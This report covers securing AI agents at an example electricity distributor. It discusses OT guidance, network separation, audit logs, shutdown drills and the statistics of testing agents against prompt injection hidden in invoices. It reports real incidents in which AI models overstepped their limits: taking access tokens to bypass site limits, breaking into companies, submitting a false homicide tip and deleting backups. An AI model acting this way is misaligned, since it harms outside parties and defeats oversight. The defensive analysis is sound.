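Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021, it shut down its entire pipeline after criminals attacked its office computers without using AI agents.

*Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021) is the Colonial Pipeline chief executive's account of the shutdown, given to Congress a month later. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on a system in the office network. A control-centre supervisor ordered a halt, and staff shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline in about 15 minutes, finishing by 6:10. Blount believed the attackers had got in through an old remote-access profile that the company no longer meant to use.

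The company did not yet know where the attack had started or how far it had spread. Blount said it stopped the pipeline to keep the malicious software out of the OT network, if it wasn't there already. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that executives most feared hackers seizing physical control of equipment. *What IT security teams can learn from the Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack* (Shier) mentions reports that financial concerns mattered as much as safety. Blount had an obvious interest in presenting the decision as a matter of safety, but his account is the more direct evidence. The case is therefore better evidence of the danger of not knowing how far an attack has spread than of the danger of losing a billing system.

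Restarting the pipeline took much longer than shutting it down. Within hours, staff were running some local lines by hand. They also collected readings in person and drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect the pipeline. The company began returning all its lines to service on the evening of 12 May, more than five days after the shutdown. By then, drivers had been panic-buying fuel, and there were shortages.

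If Colonial Pipeline had been confident that an intruder in its office network couldn't reach its control systems, it might have kept pumping. An electricity distributor would face a different choice, because its lines stay live when the control computers go down, but its operators can no longer see faults or switch lines remotely.

### Harm that nobody can undo

If an agent deletes customer records, an administrator can restore them from a backup. But if someone mistakenly closes the breaker on a line that the control room has switched off for repairs, the current could electrocute the repair crew, and reopening the breaker wouldn't reverse the harm.

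Damage can also persist after someone corrects the original error. An overloaded transformer overheats, and the heat permanently weakens its insulation. Restoring the old setting stops the overheating but does not repair the insulation, and a replacement for a large transformer can take more than a year to arrive. At a water treatment works, correcting a chemical dose does not bring back water already sent to customers.

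When the distributor rates how reversible an action is, it should compare how long the equipment takes to suffer permanent damage with how long staff need to notice and respond. If damage takes two seconds, a person watching a screen can't prevent it. Relays or similar equipment must provide the protection, so an agent should not be able to change relay settings.

### The December 2025 guidance

Nine government agencies from seven countries addressed AI inside industrial plants in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate, in collaboration with the other agencies. The guidance covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, and following it is voluntary. It has four principles:

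- **Understand AI.** Operators should learn how AI fails and train their staff to check it. A model can become less accurate as the plant changes, for example, and false alarms can distract the control room.
- **Consider whether to use AI in OT at all.** Operators should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. They should also protect the plant's data and find out what AI their equipment makers have built in.
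- **Establish governance and assurance.** Senior managers, engineers and security staff should agree who is responsible for what. They should test a system away from the live plant before using it there.
- **Build in oversight and failsafes.** Operators should keep an inventory of AI components, log their inputs and outputs, and plan how to bypass them when they fail.

The Purdue Model is a standard way of dividing an industrial company's computers into levels. Levels 0 to 3 run from sensors and controllers up to the systems that supervise a whole site, while Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. CISA says predictive models typically work at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5, where they may analyse data exported from the plant. Both of the distributor's agents fit this pattern.

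The guidance is firmest on language models, which can invent plausible but false information. CISA writes that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, where "safety" means the physical safety of people and property. CISA does not rule out AI control of equipment, but it advises operators to limit active control without a human in the loop and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

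This leaves operators to decide what counts as a safety decision. Even an economic decision, such as rerouting power to reduce losses, can affect safety by overloading a line. The distributor would be wise to treat every command that operates equipment as a safety decision and keep language models from issuing such commands.

CISA states that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, meaning physical safety in a plant. To meet that responsibility, an engineer must be able to check an AI recommendation before acting on it. CISA suggests comparing the recommendation with other evidence, such as a voltage reading or what a technician can see and hear. CISA considers it an open question whether tools that explain AI decisions are good enough for OT.

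### Running the plant by hand

CISA advises operators to make sure that any process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual control, and to set in advance the threshold for switching back. Suppose the distributor uses a model to predict transformer temperatures. If the prediction differs from the sensor reading by more than 5°C for ten minutes (assumed figures), the control software could stop using the model and go back to a fixed temperature alarm.

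Manual control requires people who still know how to do it, and CISA warns that staff may lose these skills if they rely heavily on AI. In a SANS Institute survey cited by an industry coalition in November, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, 2026). Some of the other 85% could presumably keep part of their service going, but Colonial's disruption lasted more than four days.

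Staffing is one reason manual operation is hard to sustain. Suppose 60 of the distributor's substations need two people on site around the clock, in 12-hour shifts. That takes 240 people a day (60 × 2 × 2). With 150 qualified engineers, the distributor could staff only 37 of those substations, and nobody would get a day off. It would therefore have to choose in advance which substations to staff and practise running them by hand.

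### Separating the distributor's office and plant

The distributor can put a barrier between its office and its plant with measures that mostly predate AI. The diagram shows the permitted connections.

```
OFFICE NETWORK       BUFFER NETWORK            CONTROL NETWORK

Agents, analysts <-- Copy of plant data    <-- One-way export

Engineers        --> Remote-access gateway --> Control systems

(maintenance

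windows only)

Update files     --> Update store          --> Engineer installs
```

The control network gets its own login directory, which doesn't accept office accounts. Someone who takes over the office directory can then create new accounts there without gaining permission to operate a breaker. This is less convenient, because engineers need a second account and a second security key, and the company has to close both accounts when an engineer leaves.

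A buffer network, often called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), sits between the office and the plant so that no connection runs directly between them. The remote-access gateway moves there from the group of servers that the patching agent manages, and checks engineers' logins against the control network's directory. CISA advises sending any new AI connection through an existing buffer network or a jump host, a tightly restricted computer that engineers must log in to first. The buffer adds a login and slows file transfers, and staff have to patch its servers themselves.

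One-way export lets agents analyse plant data without connecting to the plant. Every five minutes (an assumed interval), the control network sends a copy of selected readings to a buffer between it and the office network, and office systems read the copy. The strictest version uses a data diode, a device whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends data out, because they avoid giving an AI system a permanent way in.

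With one-way export, office staff work with slightly old data, and an analyst who wants another measurement has to ask an OT engineer to add it. If the export runs through a diode, the office also can't ask for a lost file to be resent. These drawbacks matter little for some uses. In CISA's fictional example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, so a five-minute delay would make no difference. The export should still contain only what the analysis needs, in case an agent leaks it.

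No agent should hold a standing credential for the control network, even for emergencies. The distributor also has to remove OT passwords from old scripts, emails and engineering files in the office, since the agent at PocketOS found the token it used in a file unrelated to its task. This separation slows the response when a controller fails at 3 a.m., because an engineer has to collect the fault data before an agent can help interpret it.

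Equipment makers can undermine this rule without the distributor noticing. CISA notes that some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection. It advises operators to ask whether a product can work on site without a connection, and to keep the ability to turn its AI features on or off.

People make all changes to the control network, during agreed maintenance windows. An update to a substation controller could go as follows:

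1. In the office, an agent reads the maker's update notes and drafts a plan.
2. An OT engineer compares the plan with the maker's instructions, checks the file's digital signature and tests the update on a spare controller.
3. The engineer places the tested file in the buffer network.
4. The control room opens the gateway for two hours (an assumed period). The engineer installs the update while a colleague watches the plant's readings.
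5. If the controller fails its checks, the engineer reinstalls the old version. The control room then closes the gateway.

The engineer should check commands from the agent's plan before copying them. Otherwise, the engineer could carry an instruction hidden in web-based update notes past every barrier and into the plant.

Maintenance windows also delay security updates. An update waits about 15 days on average if the distributor has one window a month, and about 45 if it has one a quarter. CISA warned on 30 November 2026 that attackers were using AI agents to attack more organisations at greater speed, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. The agency also recommended patching high-risk flaws first and dividing networks into segments to limit the damage from a break-in. The distributor could open an emergency window for a flaw that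 attackers are already exploiting, and rely on the buffer network to protect the plant while less urgent updates wait.

Staff can't add built-in protection to some old equipment, even when they have time to work on it. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reports that the US National Security Agency acknowledged this in October in guidance aimed mainly at defence networks. A controller that can't verify who is sending it a command depends on the surrounding network to block unauthorised access.

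Even with these barriers, the control room still depends on office scheduling. The distributor could keep a daily offline copy of work orders, contact details and network drawings in the control room. The copy may be out of date, so before switching a line, operators would still have to call the crews to confirm where they are.

### What the grid and water rules cover

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) security standards for the grid, and the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The CIP standards don't specifically address whether an AI agent may access a control system, so utilities have to apply general rules on access, remote connections and equipment changes.

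FERC staff came closest to addressing this subject in a report on 13 October 2026. They found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks that the CIP standards cover, according to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a summary by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber. Companies generally controlled the tools' access, but in different ways. FERC staff linked the issue to three requirements in CIP-004-7, which cover authorising access to control systems (R4), revoking it (R5) and managing access to sensitive information about them (R6).

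Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* explains that the report creates no new standard and that its examples are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. These general-purpose products differ greatly from an agent built to operate breakers. The audits covered only "several" companies, so they don't show how common such tools are across the grid.

The requirement on sensitive information could still affect an office agent. *Access Management for BES Cyber System Information* (Barber, 2026) describes the protected material as information that poses a direct security threat and could allow unauthorised access to the grid. Isolated details, such as a single network address, don't count. An agent that reads a utility's detailed control-network drawings might therefore need authorisation even if it can't change anything.

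Under CIP-010, utilities keep a baseline record of how their systems are configured and check changes against it. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, says a supplier's model update can change how an AI tool behaves without altering anything in that record. It recommends reviewing the tool's access after such an update, but the standard does not include that step.

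NERC has been tightening the rules for systems it classes as low-impact. Since 1 April 2026, CIP-003-9 has required utilities to control suppliers' remote access to these systems, according to Certrec's *Most Significant NERC CIP Updates for 2026*. A later version, CIP-003-11, adds controls to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious communications (Federal Register, 2026). An agent connecting remotely would presumably have to pass the same checks, but passing them wouldn't show that it should have access.

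A practitioner writing on Energy Central, an energy-industry website, argued in February that NERC should never rewrite CIP-004 to treat agents like people who have passed a background check. He reasoned that nobody can definitively audit a language model or be sure they have fixed a fault in it. Nobody can definitively audit an employee either, so his argument is not enough by itself. But combined with the risk of permanent physical harm, it is a good reason to keep agents' credentials out of the control network.

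The example distributor pays its suppliers in pounds, so the North American standards wouldn't apply to it. They might not cover most of a similar company's network in Ohio either, because the US law behind them excludes "facilities used in the local distribution of electric energy", as FERC notes in its *2025 Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits*. The Ohio company may still have to comply for particular equipment that protects the wider grid.

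Other energy authorities have begun to pay attention to AI but have not filled this gap. FERC's first compliance guidance on AI, issued in November, concerns energy trading and holds companies responsible for trades their AI directs (Baker Botts, *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance*, 2026). The Department of Energy's cybersecurity chief said in September that securing AI systems was "going to be a big area of focus" (MeriTalk, *DOE Cyber Chief Warns Industry*). New York's regulators are auditing how utilities use AI and have warned of a growing dependency on it (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, 2026).

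For water companies, the most relevant advice is still the December 2025 guidance. WaterISAC, the US water sector's information-sharing body, passed it on in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), a day after the guidance was published. The guidance has no specific rules for water treatment, so a water company considering an agent to adjust chlorine levels would have to work from the general advice against letting language models make safety decisions.

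## Detecting misuse, cutting off access and recovering

Barriers and approvals reduce the damage an agent can do, but someone still has to notice when it does something wrong, stop it and repair the results. The distributor can only do this if it was already keeping the right records.

### Records an investigator can rely on

If a clerk finds that the payment agent has released £480 for goods that never arrived, five kinds of record could help her company find out why.

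| Record | What to keep | What it could show about the £480 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model version, its instructions, and everything it read and wrote | Text in the invoice telling the agent that the goods had arrived |
| Tool | Every call with its inputs and result, including refused calls | Failed attempts to edit the order first |
| Identity | Every login and token, with its holder, purpose and expiry | Whether the request used the agent's token, and on whose behalf |
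| Network | The source, destination, time and size of each connection | A request from an unfamiliar computer |
| Receiving system | The change as the finance system recorded it | The amount, the account and the exact time |

Each of the five records has gaps that the others can fill. To match the records, the distributor needs the same task number in all of them and synchronized clocks on the systems that write them.

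Participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, computers and logins may miss prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga makes nearly the opposite complaint, that recent US guidance covers the model, its controlling program, the host computer and the network but leaves out identity records, such as tokens and the permissions of connected applications. The £480 payment suggests that both concerns are justified.

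The agent must not be able to alter any of these records, since anyone who misleads it could get it to delete the evidence. Each system should immediately send its entries to a separate store, where the sending account can add entries but not change or remove them. The people who run the agents shouldn't administer the store. The store should also raise an alert if entries stop arriving, because an agent that can't delete old entries might still prevent new ones.

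If the clerk asks the agent why it released the money, the answer will be no more reliable than the confession at PocketOS. TechRadar advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim, not evidence. The same applies to a routine report of "delivery confirmed". An investigator can use the agent's explanation as a lead but has to check it against the delivery record.

The evidence may be split between two companies, because a supplier that hosts an agent usually holds the model record while the customer holds the logs of its own systems. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recommends that buyers of AI security tests have the right to ask, months later, whether a faulty configuration affected their runs. The distributor could ask its agent supplier for the same right, and record the model version and settings for every run so it can check the answer.

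Full records can also contain personal data and passwords. MeriTalk reports that participants in the NIST workshop noted the tension between keeping prompts for investigators and protecting the information in them. The distributor could let only investigators read the full text and show everyone else the times, tool names and results.

### Why misuse can look normal

A harmful request made with a valid credential resembles an ordinary one. During an Anthropic evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to visitors' browsers. It then queried the map's server directly for data the public normally has to pay for, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

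Human attackers also use tools already on a network, a technique called "living off the land". The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that AI can make this technique faster or easier, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats*. In August, the NSA and other agencies reported that attackers targeting Siemens industrial controllers had disguised AI-generated scripts as legitimate monitoring tools.

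The £480 payment came from the usual account at the usual time and was below the agent's limit. To detect it, the distributor has to compare the payment with something the agent doesn't control, such as the delivery record. Other useful warnings include:

- a payment in the finance log with no matching call in the agent's records, which suggests a stolen credential
- a refused call to a tool the task doesn't need
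- a sudden rise in the number of suppliers paid or emails read
- any use of a canary, which is a fake record or password that no legitimate task would touch.

Anomaly detection software looks for departures from an agent's usual pattern, but most of its alerts can be false even when it is accurate. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 invoices over 20 days, and one leads to a harmful payment. If the software flags 95% of harmful payments and 1% of harmless ones, it will probably flag the harmful one, along with about 100 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 will be genuine. An alert from a canary deserves a faster response because it has few innocent explanations.

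Outside organisations often don't notice an agent's intrusion into their systems. SC Media reports that two of the affected organisations Anthropic managed to reach after its evaluation incidents had not detected the activity before they heard about it.

### Shutting down the payment agent

Suppose the payment agent opens a canary, a fake supplier record, at 2.10 on a Tuesday afternoon. The distributor could respond in eight steps:

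1. **Stop new tasks.** The scheduling software sends the agent no more invoices, and the policy decision point refuses all its calls.
2. **Revoke credentials and issued tokens.** The identity service disables the agent's key, so it can't get new tokens, and cancels the tokens it already has. An administrator also ends the login sessions of the clerk whose mailbox the agent reads.
3. **Stop sub-agents.** The identity service lists every token it issued on the payment agent's authority. Staff revoke those tokens and stop the programs using them, along with any scheduled jobs and other copies of the agent.
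4. **Hold queued payments.** Finance staff hold everything the agent has released that hasn't left the bank, including payments that look normal, and ask the bank to recall any suspicious ones that have.
5. **Preserve evidence.** Staff copy the agent's memory, files and settings, suspend automatic deletion of logs, and ask the supplier to keep its records.
6. **Rebuild.** Engineers reinstall the controlling program, instructions and tools from copies made before the incident. The new agent gets an empty memory and a new key.
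7. **Verify the controls.** Engineers replay the incident in a test copy to confirm that the new controls would stop it, and test the logs, alerts and shutdown procedure.
8. **Restart.** A named manager accepts the remaining risk in writing, and the agent returns to proposing payments only.

Some steps can happen at the same time. Finance staff can hold the payment queue while administrators revoke tokens. If the alert comes at 11.50 a.m., ten minutes before the day's payments leave, holding the queue should come first.

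Revoking an agent's access may not cut it off everywhere, because some systems accept a token until it expires without asking the identity service whether it is still valid. An administrator has to block the agent in those systems separately. Staff should also search for things the incident left behind, such as newly connected applications or notes for other agents, as TechRadar recommends. For the payment agent, the search should include email forwarding rules and changes to supplier records.

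Disconnecting one computer may also fail to contain an agent that works through several connected services, as participants in the NIST workshop noted. But Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that an organisation that can't establish an incident's scope may suspend far more than it needs to. If the distributor can cut off one agent by its identity, the finance system can stay up and clerks can process urgent invoices by hand.

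### What an agent can do before the cutoff

Workshop participants warned that agent failures may develop faster than people can respond, MeriTalk reports. The number of calls an agent completes after an alert is roughly:

calls per minute × minutes until its access ends × number of copies

Suppose one copy of the payment agent makes 30 calls a minute. An administrator needs 12 minutes to see and understand the alert, and three more to revoke the agent's access. In the worst case, a token issued just before revocation works for another ten minutes. These figures and the ten-second automatic response in the table are assumptions.

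| How the agent loses access | Time after the alert | Calls completed |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator disables its key, but issued tokens keep working | 25 minutes | 750 |
| An administrator disables its key and cancels every token | 15 minutes | 450 |
| The policy decision point suspends it automatically | 10 seconds | 5 |

With four copies running, the first figure would be 3,000. The table also leaves out the agent's actions before the alert, and there could be far more of those.

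Under the agent's original permissions, 450 payments of £9,900 would have cost the distributor £4.455 million. Under its current limits, it can release only £5,000 a day, and the money doesn't leave until noon on the next working day. If it made 30 payments a minute of £500 each, it would reach the limit in 20 seconds, before anyone could react, but staff could still cancel all the payments.

These limits don't protect information. If the agent spent 15 minutes sending emails from the accounts mailbox to an attacker, the distributor could not get those 450 emails back. A fast automatic cutoff is therefore most valuable for an agent that can both read sensitive data and send messages outside the organization.

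False alarms limit how widely the distributor can use automatic suspension. The anomaly software above would wrongly flag about five payments a day. If each false alarm suspended the agent for 30 minutes, the agent would lose two and a half hours of work a day. The distributor could suspend the agent automatically when a canary is triggered or logs are missing, and have a clerk review the other alerts.

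### The October 2026 practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) issued on 16 October 2026, lists ten practices for incidents that occur while organisations train or evaluate AI agents. The table is based mainly on a summary in The National Law Review.

| Stage | Practices | Main recommendations |
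|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Organisational readiness | Give agents minimal access and single-use machines. Route permitted network connections through a monitored gateway. Restrict ways an agent could relaunch itself or regain access. Hold drills, rate incidents by severity and use outside auditors. |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Checking and securing the monitors | Define what each agent may do. Monitor the model, controlling program, host and network. Place canaries. Keep agents away from logs, and attack the monitors to test them. |
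| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence<br>6. Stopping unwanted activity | Keep tamper-resistant logs, refused calls and copies of the model. Stop the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents. Revoke credentials and rebuild compromised systems. |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before restarting | Rebuild from verified copies. Fix or report the flaws the agent used. Replay the incident against the new controls and record the remaining risk. |
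| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying government<br>10. Informing the public | Tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, and share timelines and transcripts with them. Meet legal duties, then voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses. |

The agencies advise operators to expect agents to often find and exploit misconfigurations. They warn that an agent's output may contain an attack on the system monitoring it. For example, if the distributor uses a language model to read its logs, an instruction hidden in an invoice could reach that model too. The agencies recommend that people check key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them.

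Senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk before work starts or resumes. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies also want shutdown policies for when monitors fail or someone tampers with them. An operator following this advice would stop an agent it could no longer observe, even without evidence of harm.

The practices are voluntary. CISA says they are mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones "with reduced safeguards", but "may also apply" to organisations that deploy such agents. The National Law Review overlooks the Five Eyes guidance published in May when it calls the practices the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of agentic AI.

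The distributor can follow most of the practices, and those on evidence, revocation and restarting are directly useful to it. It can't preserve a copy of the model, because its supplier holds the model, and it doesn't need the advice on how to recover from training incidents without reinforcing the behaviour that caused them.

A TechRadar article objects that the document neglects the victims. According to the article, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party. None of those outsiders was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The objection is fair in that the document is not written for outsiders, although its practices do include notifying them and sharing evidence with them. Outsiders still have to detect the intrusion, preserve their own logs and revoke the credentials in their systems.

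### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's limits on a task or means of oversight. The definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection or by a backdoor deliberately built into a model, because an adversary's directions count as instructions. A near-miss is an event that fell short of an incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

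In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the harm, whereas in a conventional cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server. Control incidents can also happen without any hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised movement of physical equipment.

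TechRadar calls the exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot. Responders often don't know the cause of an incident at first. At 2.10 p.m., the distributor knows only that its payment agent opened a fake record. The agent may have followed instructions in an invoice, a thief may be using its token, or the model may have looked for another way to finish its task. Models can also behave differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce, so the cause may never become clear.

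If the distributor had a separate procedure for each cause, staff who wrongly blamed the model might leave an attacker in the mailbox, and staff who wrongly assumed an attack might leave other copies of a faulty agent running.

The distinction is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. After a prompt injection, the distributor has to find the message, check who else received it and block the sender. After an uninstructed action, there is no attacker to block, and every other company using the model may have the same problem, so the developer needs to know. A count that combined the two could also hide a rise in one behind a fall in the other. Another reason to separate them is that existing cybersecurity rules already cover attacks.

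The distributor should therefore take the same first steps in every case and classify the incident later, accepting "cause unknown" as an answer. To investigate, it could rerun the task in an isolated copy, 50 times with the suspicious invoice and 50 times with the suspicious sentence removed. If the agent opened the fake record in 40 of the first 50 runs and none of the second 50, the sentence would be the likely cause. If the counts were 12 and 10, the test would provide little evidence about the cause.

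Some incidents will fit both categories. For example, an attacker might use a hidden instruction to ask the agent for a contract, and when the contract system denies access, the agent might search for a password that the attacker never mentioned.

### How long detection and notification took

TechRadar compares delays of 72 days, 84 days and roughly four months in three cases from 2026. The figures measure different things, and one appears to be a day too high.

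| Case | Incident | Developer learned of it | Later disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September, after 72 days | Police notified on 7 October, after 81 days |
| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August, after at most 54 days | Services Australia notified on 10 September, after 83 days |
| Gemini's intrusions at three companies | May | End of July, after two to three months | Google confirmed them publicly on 18 September, after 110 to 140 days |

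In the first case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, according to the police statement reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, and took another nine days to tell the police. The police system had already marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic contacted them.

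The 84-day figure for Medicare, which also appears in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, runs from 18 June, the US date of the breach, to 10 September, the Australian date of OpenAI's email. According to Australian government documents reported by Information Age, the email arrived at 2.42 a.m., just under 83 days after the breach. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, which would shorten the delay to 54 days, but that date conflicts with the government documents.

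OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 of those days. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian inquiry that it is better to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

There were delays on the receiving side too. OpenAI wrote to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and Services Australia first saw the email almost 36 hours later. It took the portal offline at 6 p.m. on 15 September, more than five days after the email arrived. The distributor could avoid some of this delay by publishing a security contact that someone checks every day, including weekends, and giving its AI suppliers an emergency phone number.

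Four months passed between the intrusions and Google's public confirmation. Irregular, the company that ran the test, told Google about them at the end of July, according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). Google argued that it didn't need to disclose the intrusions because they caused no harm and, as ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports, its safety checks had worked. That is a poor reason not to tell the companies, since Gemini had entered one by guessing a password and the other two by using credentials exposed online, though it may be a reasonable argument for not telling the public. SC Media reports that Irregular notified affected parties.

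An earlier Anthropic case took longer to detect than any of these. Claude Opus 4.6's intrusion happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular all found incidents by reviewing old records. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring its evaluation logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner.

These delays are a good reason to keep logs for longer than 90 days, which TechRadar describes as a typical retention period. Services Australia confirmed the flaw in its portal 88 days after the breach. Under a 90-day policy, the relevant logs would have been deleted two days later. Assuming each of the payment agent's 500 daily runs produces one megabyte of records, a year's worth would take up about 183 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Protecting the personal data in those records would probably cost more than storing them.

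### NIST's plans for its general guidance

NIST also plans to revise SP 800-61, its general guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. It finalised the current edition, Revision 3, in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). The October practices build on that edition, but the planned update would be for a much wider group of organisations.

According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. Part B could be more useful to the distributor than the October practices, because the payment agent could cause a loss by changing a supplier's terms even if there were no attacker and every computer remained secure. A guide that covered both parts would also suit responders who don't yet know which kind of incident they face.

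NIST intends to review SP 800-92, its guidance on logs, including how to record events in a model's lifecycle and preserve evidence. It may also update SP 800-150, its guide to sharing threat information, and use practice exercises to find remaining gaps. Its road map sets no deadlines.

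## Testing the controls and meeting legal duties

The distributor has written rules for its two agents and a procedure for shutting them down. An auditor must check whether the distributor's systems follow those rules in practice. The law requires some of the same checks for many operators of essential services.

### What an auditor should ask to see

The auditor should be someone who neither built the agents nor approved their access. She should choose the samples and when each drill happens herself, because a team that picks its own examples will tend to pick ones that worked. All figures in the table are assumed.

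| Evidence | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of agents | Every agent account has an entry and a sponsor who still works there | An account has no entry, or its sponsor left in March |
| Sample of 40 refused actions | Staff can show which rule refused each call and who followed it up | Nobody looked, or the agent got the same result by another route |
| Timed revocation drill | Every system rejects the agent within five minutes | One system still accepts its token after that |
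| Restored backup | Billing runs from the copy within eight hours, with at most a day's data missing | The copy doesn't work, or the agent's account can delete it |
| Tests after model updates | Every model version in the logs has a test report from before it got full access | The logs contain a version that nobody tested |

To check the inventory, the auditor should take the list of accounts, tokens and connected applications from each of the company's systems and compare it with the register. If a clerk has connected an unapproved agent to her mailbox, the agent will appear only in the mail system's list. Mayer Brown reports that the OCC also envisages an inventory that links each use to its provider, permissions, monitoring and failover arrangements.

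If a quarter passes with no refused actions, the agent may have attempted nothing forbidden, or the policy decision point may be allowing everything. The auditor can find out which by submitting forbidden calls herself, such as an update for 51 laptops when the limit is 50, or a request with an expired token. Ordinary code decides these cases, so even one wrong decision is a fault that someone has to fix. She should also sample allowed actions, because the refusals won't include calls that the system wrongly allowed.

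For the revocation drill, a test program uses the payment agent's access to make one harmless read per second in each system, while a sub-agent does the same. The auditor then orders the shutdown without warning, perhaps at 7 p.m. on a Friday. The result is the time from that order to the last successful read in any system. If the finance system rejects the token after 40 seconds but the mail system accepts it for 11 minutes, the result is 11 minutes and the distributor fails the drill.

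The backup needs two tests. First, staff restore it to separate machines and compare the number and total value of the invoices with figures they recorded when they made the backup. Then the auditor uses the patching agent's account to try to delete the backup. A restore test alone might not have revealed the problem at PocketOS, where the backups may have been usable until the agent deleted them.

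### What 300 clean trials prove

Testing a language model is harder than testing a fixed rule, because the model can handle one invoice correctly and fail on the next. Suppose the distributor gives a new version of the payment agent 300 invoices containing hidden instructions, and it follows none of them. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. The rule of three approximates the upper 95% limit, which is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

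(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

An agent that fails 1% of the time would still produce a clean result in about one test out of 20. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the distributor would need about 3,000 clean trials.

The trials also have to be independent. If the distributor wrote 30 invoices and ran each one ten times, and the agent always treated the same invoice the same way, the distributor would have only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit would be 9.5%.

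An auditor should ask for every test run, including abandoned ones, because a team under pressure might repeat the test until it gets a clean result. If the true failure rate is 1%, the team would have about an even chance of getting a clean result within 14 attempts, even if it changed nothing between them.

Small differences between model versions are also hard to interpret. Suppose the old version failed none of its 300 trials and the new one failed three. If both were equally reliable, all three failures would occur in the new version about one time in eight. This result is weak evidence that the new version is worse, but each failure is a working attack, so the distributor should investigate all three before widening the agent's access.

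These calculations assume that real invoices resemble the test invoices, but attackers don't pick invoices at random. If 1% of an attacker's variations work, trying 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.99^300), which the attacker can then reuse. The attacker may also think of a trick that none of the 300 test invoices contained.

The distributor should therefore also hire testers who can adapt their attacks. The testers should report how long they tried and what they knew about the agent, because two days of failed attempts by people who had never seen the system would prove little.

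The most informative test may be one that assumes the model has already failed. The tester takes direct control of the agent's tool calls and tries to cause as much damage as its permissions allow. If the tester can't change a bank account or release more than £5,000 in a day, those limits hold no matter how easily an invoice might fool the model. The test gives the distributor a tested estimate of how much damage a compromised agent could do, but it doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed.

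### Binding duties and advice

Most of the guidance on AI agents is voluntary, and most of the binding rules don't mention agents. The table separates the two.

| Place | Rule | Status | Main duties | When an administrator agent falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | NIS2 directive | Binding through national law | Manage cyber risk, check that the measures work, report significant incidents | The operator is too small or in an unlisted sector |
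| EU | DORA regulation | Binding | Test important systems yearly, report major incidents, include set terms in technology contracts | The operator isn't a financial firm |
| EU | AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Provide human oversight, keep logs for at least six months | The agent has no safety role |
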